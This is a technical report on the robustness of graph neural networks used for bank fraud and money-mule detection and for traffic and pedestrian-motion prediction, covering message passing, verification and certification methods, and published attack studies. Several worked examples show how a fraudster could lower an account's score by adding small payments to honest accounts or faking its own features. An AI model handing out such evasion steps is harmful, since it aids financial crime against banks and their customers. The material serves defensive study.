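# Robustness of Graph Neural Networks in Bank Fraud Detection and Traffic Prediction for Autonomous Driving

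## How banks and vehicles use graph models, and what errors cost

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that predicts something about one item partly from data about the items connected to it. Payment companies use GNNs to find criminal accounts and payments. Map services use them to estimate how long a drive will take. Developers of self-driving cars have been adding them to the software that predicts where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will go next.

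A GNN is robust to the extent that its predictions stay correct when its input changes in ways its builders did not intend. This is a practical concern for graphs because people outside the operator's control create much of the input. Anyone who sends a payment, including a thief, adds a connection to the bank's graph. A broken road sensor or a crew closing a lane changes a road network's graph.

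"Traffic prediction" covers two tasks. Traffic forecasting means predicting speed or flow on road segments minutes to hours ahead. Motion prediction means predicting the paths of individual road users near one vehicle over the next few seconds. Forecasting errors usually waste people's time, but an error in motion prediction can kill a pedestrian.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a simple payment graph, each node is an account, and an edge joins two accounts when one has paid the other. Nodes carry features, which are numbers that describe them, such as the age of an account or the share of incoming money that leaves within a day. In a road-sensor graph, each node is a sensor, its feature is a series of recent speed readings, and edges join sensors along connected roads. Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues (2021) note in *ETA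 Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* that most of the influential research on traffic forecasting assumes a graph of this kind, with a time series at every node.

The model works in rounds of message passing, the step in which each node updates its representation (the list of numbers that stands for it inside the model) from those of its neighbours. Cheng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Financial Fraud Detection*, and Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety in Graph Machine Learning*, write round k in nearly the same form:

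$$m_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)$$

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{UPDATE}\left(h_v^{(k-1)},\, m_v^{(k)}\right)$$

Here h is a node's representation, N(v) is the set of neighbours of node v, and m is a summary of the neighbours' representations. AGGREGATE can be a sum, a mean or a weighted mean. UPDATE combines m with the node's current representation.

In an example with four accounts, A to D, A has exchanged payments with B and C, and C has also exchanged payments with D. Each account has one feature, the share of its incoming money that leaves within a day. AGGREGATE takes the mean of the neighbors' values, and UPDATE averages that mean with the account's old value.

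| Account | Neighbours | Start | Mean of neighbours | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.525 |
| B | A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.550 |
| C | A, D | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.475 |
| D | C | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.450 |

Account A looked harmless on its own. After one round its value has more than doubled, because it deals with two accounts that pass money straight through. A second round would also bring A a little information about D through C, although A has never dealt with D. In general, k rounds carry information across k edges. The first round also moved the four values much closer together, and after many rounds they would be hard to tell apart. Cheng and colleagues list this effect, called over-smoothing, among the weaknesses of one common type of GNN.

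A real model stores many numbers for each node, and training sets the weights in the two functions so that the final scores fit past cases of known fraud or traffic. In *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, Bahi (2026) identifies two properties that make the design general: the order of a node's neighbours doesn't affect the result, and every node uses the same update rule, so one trained model can run on graphs of any size. Bahi attributes both the strengths and the characteristic failures of GNNs to these properties.

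### Scoring accounts and payments

Graph models are well suited to finding money mules, bank customers who receive criminal money and pass it on, sometimes for a cut and sometimes without knowing what the account is being used for. Each transfer on its own looks like a salary or a cash withdrawal. Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, tried to find mules in five years of Indian retail-banking records released by the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub. They made every row of the database a node: accounts, customers, transactions, counterparties, branches, addresses and postal codes. An edge joins two rows when one refers to the other. Two accounts that share an address are therefore two edges apart, and three rounds of message passing are enough to link them.

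The data contained 94,063 usable labelled accounts, 2.6% of them mules. On accounts held back from training, the model found about nine in ten mules. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that were mules, was 83%, and it wrongly flagged 0.5% of the honest accounts. It found 115 more mules than the strongest decision-tree model, although two of the tree models did better over the first hundred alerts. Ahmad and Deodhar cut off each mule's history a day before the bank flagged the account. Honest accounts have no such date, so the researchers cut off their histories a day before the last transaction. They acknowledge that the model could pick up any regularity in how they chose the cutoffs. The study used historical records, and they describe real monitoring systems as still largely based on rules and thresholds.

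WeChat Pay in China is the better-documented case of a GNN in operation. *Grad* (2025), written by the developers of a new fraud model, describes a two-stage process. Blacklists and fixed rules first check every user and immediately block any match. The graph model then scores the remaining users. In an online test on the platform, the new model reached an AUC of 93.3, against 80.3 for the better of two models already running. (AUC, here in percent, is the chance that a model ranks a random fraudster above a random honest user.) A separate GNN scores users for credit risk on the same service, which is known domestically as Weixin Pay. *Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning* (2026), written by that model's developers, reports that it scores a million users in 2.78 seconds.

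The time available to act on a fraud score depends on the type of payment. Kurshan and Shen (2021), in *Graph Computing for Financial Crime and Fraud Detection*, explain that a payment system typically has milliseconds to process a whole transaction, including its fraud score. For cards, software approves or declines the payment, and analysts or automatic text messages follow up on alerts afterwards. For wire transfers and bill payments, staff may have until the end of the business day or the payment's deadline. Banks can score whole accounts or devices offline, and may blacklist an account with a high score.

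GNNs struggle to respond within those milliseconds because fetching a node's neighbours takes time. *BRIGHT* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines eBay's payment graph, where edges link each purchase to its email, shipping address, device and phone number. It reports that ordinary GNN inference takes hundreds of milliseconds or even several seconds. Its method computes and stores the representations of addresses and devices in advance, leaving only the last step for the moment of purchase. This cut the slowest response times by more than 75%. But stored representations can presumably be out of date, so a device that a thief first used in the morning may still look safe at noon.

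Banks can also keep the GNN out of live payment checks. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) proposes checking card payments with a tree model that takes 0.6 milliseconds. The GNN, which takes 28.4 milliseconds, would look for fraud rings overnight.

Payment platforms and marketplaces have published most of this detail, while banks disclose much less. Ahmad and Deodhar point out that earlier research on mule accounts consistently relies on proprietary data. Customers rarely learn whether a rule, a tree model or a GNN stopped their payment. This lack of disclosure limits what anyone can conclude from attacks on published models, especially if Bahi is right that the architectures at the top of public leaderboards are seldom deployed.

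### Forecasting traffic

Google Maps has used a GNN to predict arrival times since at least 2021. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues divide roads into segments of 50 to 100 metres on average, make each segment a node, and connect segments that touch. About twenty consecutive segments form a "supersegment", a stretch that many drivers follow. The features include speeds from roughly the preceding half hour and average speeds for the same time of day and week over the past 17 weeks. For each supersegment, the model predicts the travel time for a driver who enters it now or in 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes. Most research models forecast speeds instead, but the two tasks depend on much the same data.

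When somebody asks for a route, the server looks up stored predictions and interpolates between them instead of running the network each time. The team tested a refresh every 15 seconds and found no measurable loss of accuracy with intervals of up to two minutes. About a million supersegments cover the common routes, and simpler models handle quieter roads.

In cities like Sydney, the new model cut the number of badly wrong arrival times by more than 40% compared with the system it replaced. The graph probably accounts for only part of that improvement. The team also tested a neural network that received the same segments without the edges between them. For trips in New York starting immediately, its typical error per supersegment was 37.3 seconds, compared with 36.8 for the GNN and 42.3 for a plain sum of current travel times. The edges gave a statistically significant improvement, but most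 of the gain over the plain sum came from learning on good speed data, so wrong speeds may well be a bigger danger to this model than wrong edges.

Baidu Maps instead builds its graph by linking road segments whose traffic patterns correlate, so that its model, *DuETA* (2022), can follow a jam as it spreads to distant streets. According to the paper, the system serves billions of requests a day. If edges come from correlations in the data, false readings could in principle change the edges as well as the features.

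Drivers act on these traffic forecasts within minutes, when they choose a route or decide when to leave. Delivery firms use them to set promised delivery times, and ride-hailing companies use them to send cars to customers. A robotaxi fleet can use them to pick a route or decide which car to send, but the forecasts are not used for braking or steering.

### Predicting nearby road users

Braking and steering depend on motion prediction, which uses a graph that covers only the scene around one vehicle and changes continually. The nodes are nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, often along with fixed elements such as lanes and crosswalks. The edges represent how one node may influence another, such as a pedestrian causing a car to slow.

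Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything, everywhere, all at once* describes the system used by Zoox, the robotaxi company that Amazon owns. The vehicle's sensors first locate and track everyone in the scene. The prediction software then produces a set of possible paths for each of them, with a probability for each path, up to about eight seconds ahead. It repeats this every tenth of a second. The paths go without human review to the planner, the software that decides how the vehicle will move.

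Zoox's engineers describe using a convolutional network for this work, the kind of model usually used for images, rather than a GNN. Its input is a picture of the scene from above, with about 60 layers of information (one layer might mark pedestrians who are holding a phone). The article describes a GNN as a step the team was then taking to improve the predictions. The article is undated and does not establish that a GNN has ever been used to drive paying passengers in traffic.

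So there is no confirmed deployment comparable to Google's. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (August 2026) reported that Zoox had begun charging passengers in Las Vegas, that the United States has no federal performance standards for autonomous vehicles, and that developers largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough. Outsiders know little about how they decide. Experiments on published motion-prediction models show how such models can fail, but whether the cars now on the road share those failures is mostly guesswork.

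### Who or what changes the graph

A perturbation is any change to the features, edges or nodes of the input graph, deliberate or accidental. If the bank in the four-account example sends every account above 0.5 to an analyst, it would send account A, which is at 0.525. But if A's owner first makes one small payment to D, whose value is 0.10, the mean over A's neighbours drops from 0.85 to 0.60. A's own value then drops to 0.40, and the bank doesn't send it to the analyst. A single new edge can have this effect because A has so few neighbours that adding one changes their average substantially.

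Researchers who test a model against attacks set a budget, which limits how much of the graph the attacker may change. In the example, the budget was one edge. They also state a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants. These choices largely determine how realistic the test is. A fraudster can open accounts, send money and register a false address, but normally cannot delete a stranger's payments from the bank's records. An experiment that lets the attacker rewrite any edge therefore does not measure the risk a bank faces from its customers.

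Evasion means changing the input to a trained model, while poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns. The same behaviour can do both. Kurshan and Shen describe fraud rings that "prime" an account they have taken over by first sending small amounts to their own account, so that the large transfer later looks normal. The small transfers help the large one evade the bank's current model. If the bank records them as honest and trains its next model on them, they also poison that model's training data.

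In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate which change will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know them and has to learn from the model's outputs or practise on a self-built substitute, called a surrogate model. Most outside criminals presumably work in the black-box setting, but they get feedback when a payment is declined. Kurshan and Shen report that criminal organisations often switch tactics immediately after a machine-learning system declines their payments.

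Attackers are only one source of perturbations. Wang and colleagues sort threats to graph models into those that arise from how the model learns, those that arise from the data, and deliberate attacks. For safety requirements, it is more useful to sort changes in the input by whether they come from an adversary, a fault, or a change in the world.

A model that withstands a thousand random changes can still fail on one that an adversary chose carefully, so average results say little about its resistance to attack. Faults, such as frozen sensors and missing fields in data feeds, are not aimed at a model's weaknesses. Ahmad and Deodhar dropped the internet-address column from their bank data partly because 66% of its entries were empty. Operators can count faults and test at the rates they observe, though one failed feed may disable many nodes at once. When the world changes, the data are correct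 but the patterns the model learned are out of date. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues trained the models for their offline tests on traffic from January 2020 and collected data for online evaluation that November, and they warned that the pandemic might have affected the later figures.

A missing edge between two accounts looks the same in the model's input whether a criminal avoided the payment, a computer lost the record, or customers moved to another payment app. The remedy depends on the cause. Retraining on recent data helps when conditions have changed, but it makes the model worse if an attacker planted that data.

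### What a mistake costs

As an illustration, suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model has a recall of 80%, meaning it catches 80% of the frauds, and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, meaning it stops 0.5% of the honest payments. On an ordinary day, the bank catches 800 frauds, misses 200 and stops 4,995 honest payments.

Only about 14% of the stopped payments are therefore fraudulent. The equivalent figure for Ahmad and Deodhar was 83% at the same false-positive rate, mainly because one in 38 of their accounts was a mule, whereas one in a thousand payments here is fraudulent.

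If an attack cuts recall to 60%, another 200 frauds pass each day, and the number of missed frauds doubles to 400. The 4,995 false alarms remain, because the attackers did nothing to honest customers' payments. The number of stopped payments therefore falls from 5,795 to 5,595, a drop of about 3.5% that the bank could easily mistake for a quiet day. The losses come to light when victims complain, which can take a long time. According to figures Kurshan and Shen cite, close to 58% of identity theft cases surface only after four months, and about a quarter only after two years.

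The bank can respond by lowering the score at which it stops a payment. If it has to accept a false-positive rate of 1% to get recall back to 80%, it will stop 9,990 honest payments a day. It will then miss no more frauds than before the attack, but nearly 5,000 more honest customers a day will have their cards declined at the till.

These errors do harm, but people can repair many of them. An analyst can release a payment, and a bank can refund a victim or freeze an account, though money that has passed through several mules may be impossible to recover. Errors in traffic forecasts can also be corrected. The driver arrives late, but the next forecast uses newer data. However, a popular map service can give the same wrong forecast to everyone on a road.

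A motion-prediction error leaves no time for review. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and a pedestrian 20 metres ahead is about to step into its path. Braking at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road, the car needs about 12 metres to stop. If the software wrongly predicts for half a second that the pedestrian will stay on the kerb, and the planner relies on that prediction alone, the car travels 7 metres before braking and stops about a metre short of the pedestrian. If the error lasts a full second, the car hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. The opposite error is also dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian who never steps out may be hit from behind.

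A system that makes a new prediction every tenth of a second has many chances to correct an error, and this car travels only 1.4 metres between predictions. A perturbation that keeps the prediction wrong for ten cycles in a row is more dangerous, and a test that scores each prediction separately can miss it.

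## What mathematics can prove about small changes to a graph

In the four-account example, one small payment moved account A below the bank's threshold. A bank would like to know in advance which accounts can escape detection this way, and how many payments it would take. Researchers can prove the answer for small models and narrowly defined changes, but so far the proofs cover much less than a bank or a carmaker needs.

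### How added links dilute a score

Suppose a model scores an account by taking the mean of its own value and the values of all the accounts it has dealt with. The rule in the earlier example instead gave the account's own value half the weight. An account and its two neighbours each start with a value of 0.9, so the account scores 0.9, and the bank investigates any score above 0.5. The owner then makes small payments to four ordinary accounts, each with a value of 0.1. The score falls to (3 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1) / 7 = 0.44, so the bank doesn't investigate, although the account's own value is still 0.9.

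Three payments would have brought the mean to exactly 0.5. With these numbers, the owner always needs more low-scoring links than there are high-scoring accounts in the mean, so an account with 50 suspicious neighbours would need 52 low-scoring links. For most newly opened mule accounts, a handful would probably be enough.

The score can also fall without any new link to the account. Suppose the two neighbours have transacted only with this account, and each then makes seven payments to accounts scoring 0.1. After one round of message passing, each neighbour's score drops to (2 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1) / 9 = 0.28. After the second round, the original account's score drops to 0.49. This takes fourteen payments instead of four, but an analyst who looks only at the account's own records will find nothing new.

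Other ways of combining neighbours' values fail differently. The table compares the suspicious account with an honest one that starts at 0.1, has two neighbours at 0.1, and then receives one payment from an account at 0.9.

| Aggregation | Suspicious account, before | After four links to 0.1 | Honest account, before | After one link to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
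| Sum | 2.70 | 3.10 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Extra links can't dilute the maximum, but a single payment from a criminal makes an honest customer look like a criminal. The sum goes up with every new link, so a shop with a hundred honest customers scores 10.1 and looks far more suspicious than the mule. Real models multiply these values by learned weights, some of them negative, so extra links can also lower a sum.

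### The question a proof has to answer

Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, give a definition that fits most work in the area. Take a graph G, a target node t and a trained model f. The tester chooses a set of "fragile" edges that the attacker may add or delete, a limit on the total number of changes, a limit per node, and a range for each feature of each node. Together these choices define Q(G), the set of all graphs the attacker could produce. The model is robust at t if

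$$f(\tilde{G}, t) = f(G, t) \quad \text{for every } \tilde{G} \in Q(G)$$

A robustness certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a graph G can flip a given prediction. Most methods use the margin, which for a flagged account is its fraud score minus its honest score. If the smallest margin over Q(G), the set of graphs that allowed changes can produce, is above zero, the account stays flagged under every allowed change.

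Liu and colleagues stress that many failed attacks do not prove a model is robust, because the next attack may work. Training a model on attacked examples may make it more robust, but that isn't a proof either.

Checking every graph in Q(G) is infeasible even for modest sets. The effect of a small change in a feature such as account age is usually easy to bound, but an edge is either present or absent, and a set of F fragile edges gives 2^F possible graphs (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019, *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*). Even with a budget on changes, the number can be very large. If a customer could pay any of 1,000 accounts but can make at most four payments, there are about 41.6 billion graphs to check for that customer alone. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) shows that the problem is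 NP-complete even for a single fixed GNN, so no known method stays fast on every case as the graph grows.

### When the prediction ought to change

The definition assumes that the right answer is the same for every graph in Q(G). This is usually safe for photographs, since altering a few pixels doesn't turn a cat into a dog, but it is often wrong for graphs. If someone starts paying rent, an electricity supplier and a dentist from an account, those payments are real evidence that the account is ordinary. A sensor whose reading drops from 100 km/h to 15 may be broken, or it may be the first to register a jam. If no single sensor could change the forecast, the forecast would miss a jam that only one sensor had registered.

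*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) makes the assumption explicit by adding a reference classifier, which stands in for the true answer. For a node that the model and the reference initially classify the same way, a change to the graph is adversarial if it changes the model's prediction but not the reference's. If it changes the reference's prediction but not the model's, the model is "over-robust", meaning that its prediction should have changed too.

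Such a reference is normally unavailable, so Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs. They assigned each node to one of two classes with equal probability and drew its features from a bell curve centred on a value for that class. They then joined each pair of nodes with one probability if their classes matched and another if they differed. Because they knew how the graphs were generated, they could compute the best possible classifier and use it as the reference. For most nodes, the budgets common in the literature allowed a large share of graphs on which the best answer had changed. Every GNN they tested was over-robust, and a considerable part of what a conventional test would have counted as robustness was a failure to respond to such changes.

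Low-degree nodes are again the reason, because a budget of two or three edges can replace the whole neighbourhood of a node that has only two edges.

A model that labels every account honest has no adversarial examples, because its output never changes. It would pass any test of stability but catch no fraud. A robustness certificate is therefore useful to a buyer only alongside figures for how much fraud the model catches. Gosch and colleagues prove that stability and accuracy are compatible in principle, because for a node newly added to a graph, some classifier is as accurate as possible, has no adversarial examples, and still changes its label when it should. The proof doesn't provide a way to find that classifier for a bank's data.

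Their standard is difficult to apply to fraud. Their reference classifier picks whichever class is more probable given how the data normally arise, and their artificial graphs include no deliberate deception. A mule who makes four small payments to respectable accounts is still a mule. But if honest customers make such payments more often than mules do, the best classifier for ordinary data will lower the mule's score. By their definition, a GNN that does the same has made no error, even though the bank is worse off. For fraud, Q(G) should probably include the changes a criminal can make easily and exclude those that are hard to fake, such as years of salary from a real employer.

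### Bounds from convex relaxation

The easiest proofs use ranges of values instead of checking individual graphs. In the dilution example, suppose the owner can add at most two links and no account scores below 0.1. The lowest possible mean is then (2.7 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.58. Because this is above 0.5, we know without testing each pair that no pair of payments will help the owner.

For a real network, the same calculation runs through every number in every layer, from the input to the final score. The ranges widen along the way because the lowest value of one number may require deleting an edge that the highest value of another requires keeping, and the calculation allows both at once. Liu and colleagues measured this widening on a graph of Yelp reviews, with one edge deletion allowed. For a model with sum aggregation, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds grew from 1.8 after the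 first layer to 712 after the third. For mean aggregation, it grew from 0.09 to 12. A range that wide often includes both "fraud" and "honest", so it can't prove that the prediction stays the same.

*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) passes a set of possible inputs through the network and checks that every output in the resulting set has the same class. It also allows for uncertain edge features, which is necessary for payment graphs because the amount and time of a payment are stored on its edge.

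Bojchevski and Günnemann proposed what they describe as the first certificates for changes to edges. Their method covers GNNs in which a network scores every node from its own features alone, and the model then averages those scores with weights from personalised PageRank. These weights are the shares of time spent at each node by a random walker who keeps jumping back to the account being classified. Changing an edge alters the weights but not the scores, so the margin is a weighted sum.

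If the budget limits only the changes at each node, an algorithm can find the worst graph exactly. It starts from an arbitrary choice of edges, calculates how much each possible edge change would reduce the margin, makes the most damaging changes each node's budget allows, and repeats until the choice of edges stops changing. This takes polynomial time, and one run per pair of classes is enough for every node in the graph.

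A limit on the total number of changes makes the problem hard, because spending the budget at one node leaves less for the others. Bojchevski and Günnemann then settle for a bound:

1. They add one auxiliary node per fragile edge, which turns the attacker's problem into a series of yes-or-no choices.
2. They write those choices as an optimisation problem in which products of variables express the total budget.
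3. They replace the products with looser linear conditions. The problem becomes convex, which means that a solver can find its lowest point efficiently without getting stuck in a merely local dip.

The third step, relaxation, admits solutions that match no real graph, roughly as if the attacker could make 0.4 of a payment. The enlarged set still contains every real graph, so the true worst margin can't be lower than the relaxed one. If the relaxed margin is above zero, the account's prediction is proven stable. A relaxed margin below zero is inconclusive, because it may come entirely from the impossible graphs.

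### Exact answers from constraint solving

Exact verification, if it finishes, either proves that no attack exists or finds one. Liu and colleagues wrote a program for this called GNNev. It creates a yes-or-no variable for each fragile edge and a numerical variable for each feature, with the budgets as constraints, and adds equations that reproduce the GNN layer by layer. It then adds the condition that some other class scores at least as high as the predicted one, and passes everything to a commercial solver. Any solution is an attack, and if there is no solution, no attack exists.

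The program saves time by starting with the last layer and using only ranges for the values from earlier layers. If this is enough to rule out an attack, it stops. Otherwise, it adds the preceding layer and tries again.

Liu and colleagues ran GNNev on two graphs of review fraud, one of Amazon users and one of Yelp reviews. Neither graph covers bank fraud. The model was GraphSAGE, a widely used kind of GNN, with three layers and mean aggregation. They drew 1,000 correctly classified nodes from each graph, each with between 2 and 200 other nodes within three steps.

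One experiment let a single feature vary between the lowest and highest values found in the data. For the worst feature, this broke 75.8% of the predictions. On Yelp, varying any one of 13 of the 32 features was enough to break the predictions for half of the sampled nodes. In a case study on Amazon, letting only the username length vary between 1 and 10 broke the predictions for 29.1% of nodes.

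The username result is the more worrying of the two, because anybody can pick a different username. The 75.8% is harder to interpret because it comes from moving a feature across its whole observed range, which is not a small change. Doing that while all the other features stay fixed may produce a user who could not exist. Liu and colleagues also don't state whether the feature could change only at the target or at every node around it. Their general set-up gives every node in the neighbourhood its own range, but a fraudster doesn't choose other people's usernames. Both percentages count honest users who would come under suspicion as well as fraudsters who would escape detection.

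Changing edges also broke some predictions, and when it did, three or fewer changes were usually enough. On the Amazon graph, the model using mean aggregation was less robust than the sum and maximum versions, as the dilution example would suggest. It was also the most accurate, at 97.6% on test data against 96.2% for maximum and 96.0% for sum, so a team choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the least robust model.

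However, GNNev slows down sharply as the set of fragile edges grows, so its tests of added edges on the Amazon and Yelp graphs allowed only one randomly chosen new edge into each node. Exact verification handles added edges worst, yet they are the threat that matters most to a bank, because a fraudster can pay almost anyone.

Lu, Tan and Benedikt's program, RobLight, is much faster than GNNev. It uses a quick check instead of a general-purpose solver. The check can return "attack found", "no attack possible" or "unknown". If the result is "unknown", RobLight picks one uncertain edge and runs the check on the graph with and without that edge. On Cora, a graph of citations between research papers, RobLight settled 10,822 of 10,832 cases for a four-layer model with sum aggregation, in 0.3 seconds on average. GNNev settled 8,122 within the limit of 300 seconds per case, and those took 23 seconds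 on average.

RobLight can also compute exactly how many edge deletions a prediction can withstand. For the same kind of model on Cora, deleting one well-chosen edge changed the prediction for 580 of 2,708 papers. The predictions for another 1,442 stayed the same under every deletion the test allowed.

Even so, the largest graph in these experiments on individual nodes had 3,312 nodes, and nodes had about two incoming edges on average. The attacker could delete up to ten edges but add none, whereas money mules mostly add payments. Node features stayed fixed, and none of the test graphs came from fraud or traffic data.

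### Votes over noisy copies

In randomized smoothing, the tester adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and takes a vote or an average. This requires no analysis of the network itself. A small deliberate change shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the result of a vote won by a large margin. For a payment graph, the noise would be random edge additions and deletions, while for road users it can be small shifts in their recorded positions.

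Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, use the second kind on pedestrians. Their models receive eight past positions, 0.4 seconds apart, and predict the next twelve. A prediction counts as safe if its average distance from the path the pedestrian really took, the average displacement error (ADE), is below a threshold s. The certificate takes three steps:

1. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the past positions, and repeat this n times.
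2. Count how many noisy copies lead to safe predictions, and compute a cautious lower estimate p of the true share.
3. If p is above one half, calculate the certified radius

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.3 metres and p is 84%, the radius R is 0.3 metres. No change smaller than R to the past positions can push the share of safe predictions below one half, even if an attacker chooses the change.

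The strictest version requires practically all of a model's predicted paths to be safe, not just the best one. Zhang and colleagues report it for a single pedestrian from ETH/UCY, a standard collection of pedestrian recordings, with σ at 0.3 metres:

| Smoothed model | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| MID | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
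| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 m | 0.48 m | 0.70 m |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 m | 0.38 m | 0.56 m |

The figure of 0.73 is the most that 1,000 noisy copies can certify at this noise level. For one pedestrian in drone footage, the MID model's radius grew from 4.39 to 7.29 pixels as the threshold rose from 40 to 70 pixels. Two pedestrians are too few to show how often such radii occur in traffic. The team's larger test used 500 samples from each collection, but it counted a case as safe if the best of 20 predicted paths was close to the actual path. A car cannot identify which of the 20 is best.

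A radius of 0.73 metres also allows less movement than it seems to, because it limits the combined size of all the shifts. If all eight past positions move by the same distance, each can move by only about 26 centimetres, and by less if the pedestrian's neighbours are shifted as well. The threshold of two metres for the average error is a bigger problem, because two metres can separate a pedestrian on the kerb from one in the lane. It is also more than the margin in the earlier braking example, where the car stopped about one metre short of the pedestrian.

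A vehicle also cannot compute this certificate while driving, because the calculation needs the path the pedestrian actually took, which is known only afterwards. One certificate also takes a million predictions, 1,000 for each of 1,000 noisy copies. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, not the original, and it is statistical, with a small chance that the estimate p was too high. Smoothing can also reduce accuracy. At the strongest noise, MemoNet's average error rose from 0.21 to 0.59 metres, although Trajectron++ improved slightly. This report discusses the measured effect of smoothing on models that predict vehicles alongside the attack experiments on those models.

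### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the changes in Q(G). GNNev and RobLight both keep the set of nodes fixed, so their proofs don't cover a criminal who opens new accounts. A tester could add some unused accounts to the graph beforehand and let the attacker connect them, but this would make the problem larger. Both programs also allow only one edge in each direction between two nodes, so repeated payments from one customer to another can't have separate edges. For pedestrians, Zhang and colleagues certify against shifted positions, but not against a sensor missing a pedestrian entirely.

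The proof also takes the original prediction as given. If the model wrongly scores a mule as honest, the proof shows that small changes to the graph won't correct the error. This is one reason wrong labels matter, since mules the bank hasn't caught are labeled as honest customers in its training data.

Poisoning needs a separate kind of certificate. The usual method is to split the data into many parts, train one model on each and let the models vote. Each false label affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. If 71 of 101 models vote "mule" and 30 vote "honest", an attacker must corrupt more than 20 labels to change the result. This works fairly well for photographs, but *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that it fails on graphs, which have too few labels and edges to split this way. On Cora-ML, another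 citation graph, splitting the labels into 80 parts cut accuracy from about 79% to around 40%. Splitting the edges into more than 50 parts left hardly any in each, so the GNNs became almost like ordinary neural networks, which don't use connections between nodes.

They remedy this by filling in each part with labels and edges that a model has guessed, and they report stronger guarantees as a result. A bank would face the same shortage. Ahmad and Deodhar's data contained roughly 2,400 known mules, which would leave about 24 for each of 101 models.

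Graph size may be less of an obstacle for traffic prediction. A road segment touches only a few others, and Google's model works on stretches of about twenty segments, well within the size these programs can handle. But a travel time is a number, not a class, so a useful certificate would have to bound how many seconds the forecast can change. Neither the GNNev paper nor the RobLight paper tests that.

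Certificates are a much worse fit for payment graphs. If every account has 30 neighbours, three steps can reach up to 27,000 nodes, while Liu and colleagues sampled only nodes whose neighbourhoods had at most 200. Big employers and utilities enlarge neighbourhoods further, since two customers of the same electricity company are only two steps apart. In Ahmad and Deodhar's graph, where postal codes are also nodes, three rounds of message passing can bring in information from much of a town. A certificate would also go out of date quickly, because it applies to one account in one version of the graph, and any new payment in that account's neighbourhood creates a new version.

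## Attack experiments on fraud and money-laundering detectors

Nobody can yet certify the robustness of a fraud detector on a payment graph of realistic size, so researchers test it mostly by attacking the detector. The damage from an attack is a lower bound on the worst case under its threat model, because a better search might find a more harmful attack.

### Camouflage and the first defence

The best-known defence, from *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020), predates the attacks that tested it. The paper describes two ways fraudsters hide from a GNN. In feature camouflage, they alter their own data, for instance by adding special characters to a fake review so that a text filter no longer recognises it. In relation camouflage, they connect to many honest users, which lowers their fraud score.

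Their model, CARE-GNN, ignores neighbours that look unlike the node it is scoring:

1. A small network guesses from each node's own features whether it is fraudulent. The similarity of two nodes is one minus the difference between their guesses.
2. For each type of link, such as a shared device, the model ranks a node's neighbours by similarity and keeps a top share p of them.
3. During training, the model moves p up or down in small steps, depending on whether the neighbours it keeps are becoming more similar.

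In the earlier dilution example, four payments to honest accounts brought a suspicious account's score down to 0.44. A filter that keeps the more similar half of the account's six neighbours would keep the two suspicious ones and one honest one. The score would be 0.70, and the bank would investigate. The owner would need ten payments instead of four to bring it back down to 0.44.

But the filter relies on the account's own features, and the owner controls some of those. If the owner also makes the account's value look like 0.1, the filter keeps three honest neighbours and removes the two suspicious ones. The score falls to 0.10, compared with 0.33 without the filter. In this toy case, the filter helps the criminal when the two kinds of camouflage are combined.

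Dou and colleagues trained the guessing network on cases labelled by experts, because even people cannot recognise some camouflaged reviews. They conceded that no practical detector will capture such adaptable fraudsters exactly. CARE-GNN outperformed earlier GNNs on two existing fraud datasets, but the fraudsters in those datasets had never had to evade it.

### Simulated gangs that add new nodes

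In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), of the South Korean university KAIST, tested attacks on graph neural networks that detect fraud. Their program, MonTi, simulates a gang whose members are already in the graph. The gang adds new nodes so that the detector will classify its members as honest. The researchers used three graphs: news articles shared on Twitter, Yelp reviews, and claims from an unnamed medical insurer. In the news graph, a gang is the set of fake articles that one user tweeted.

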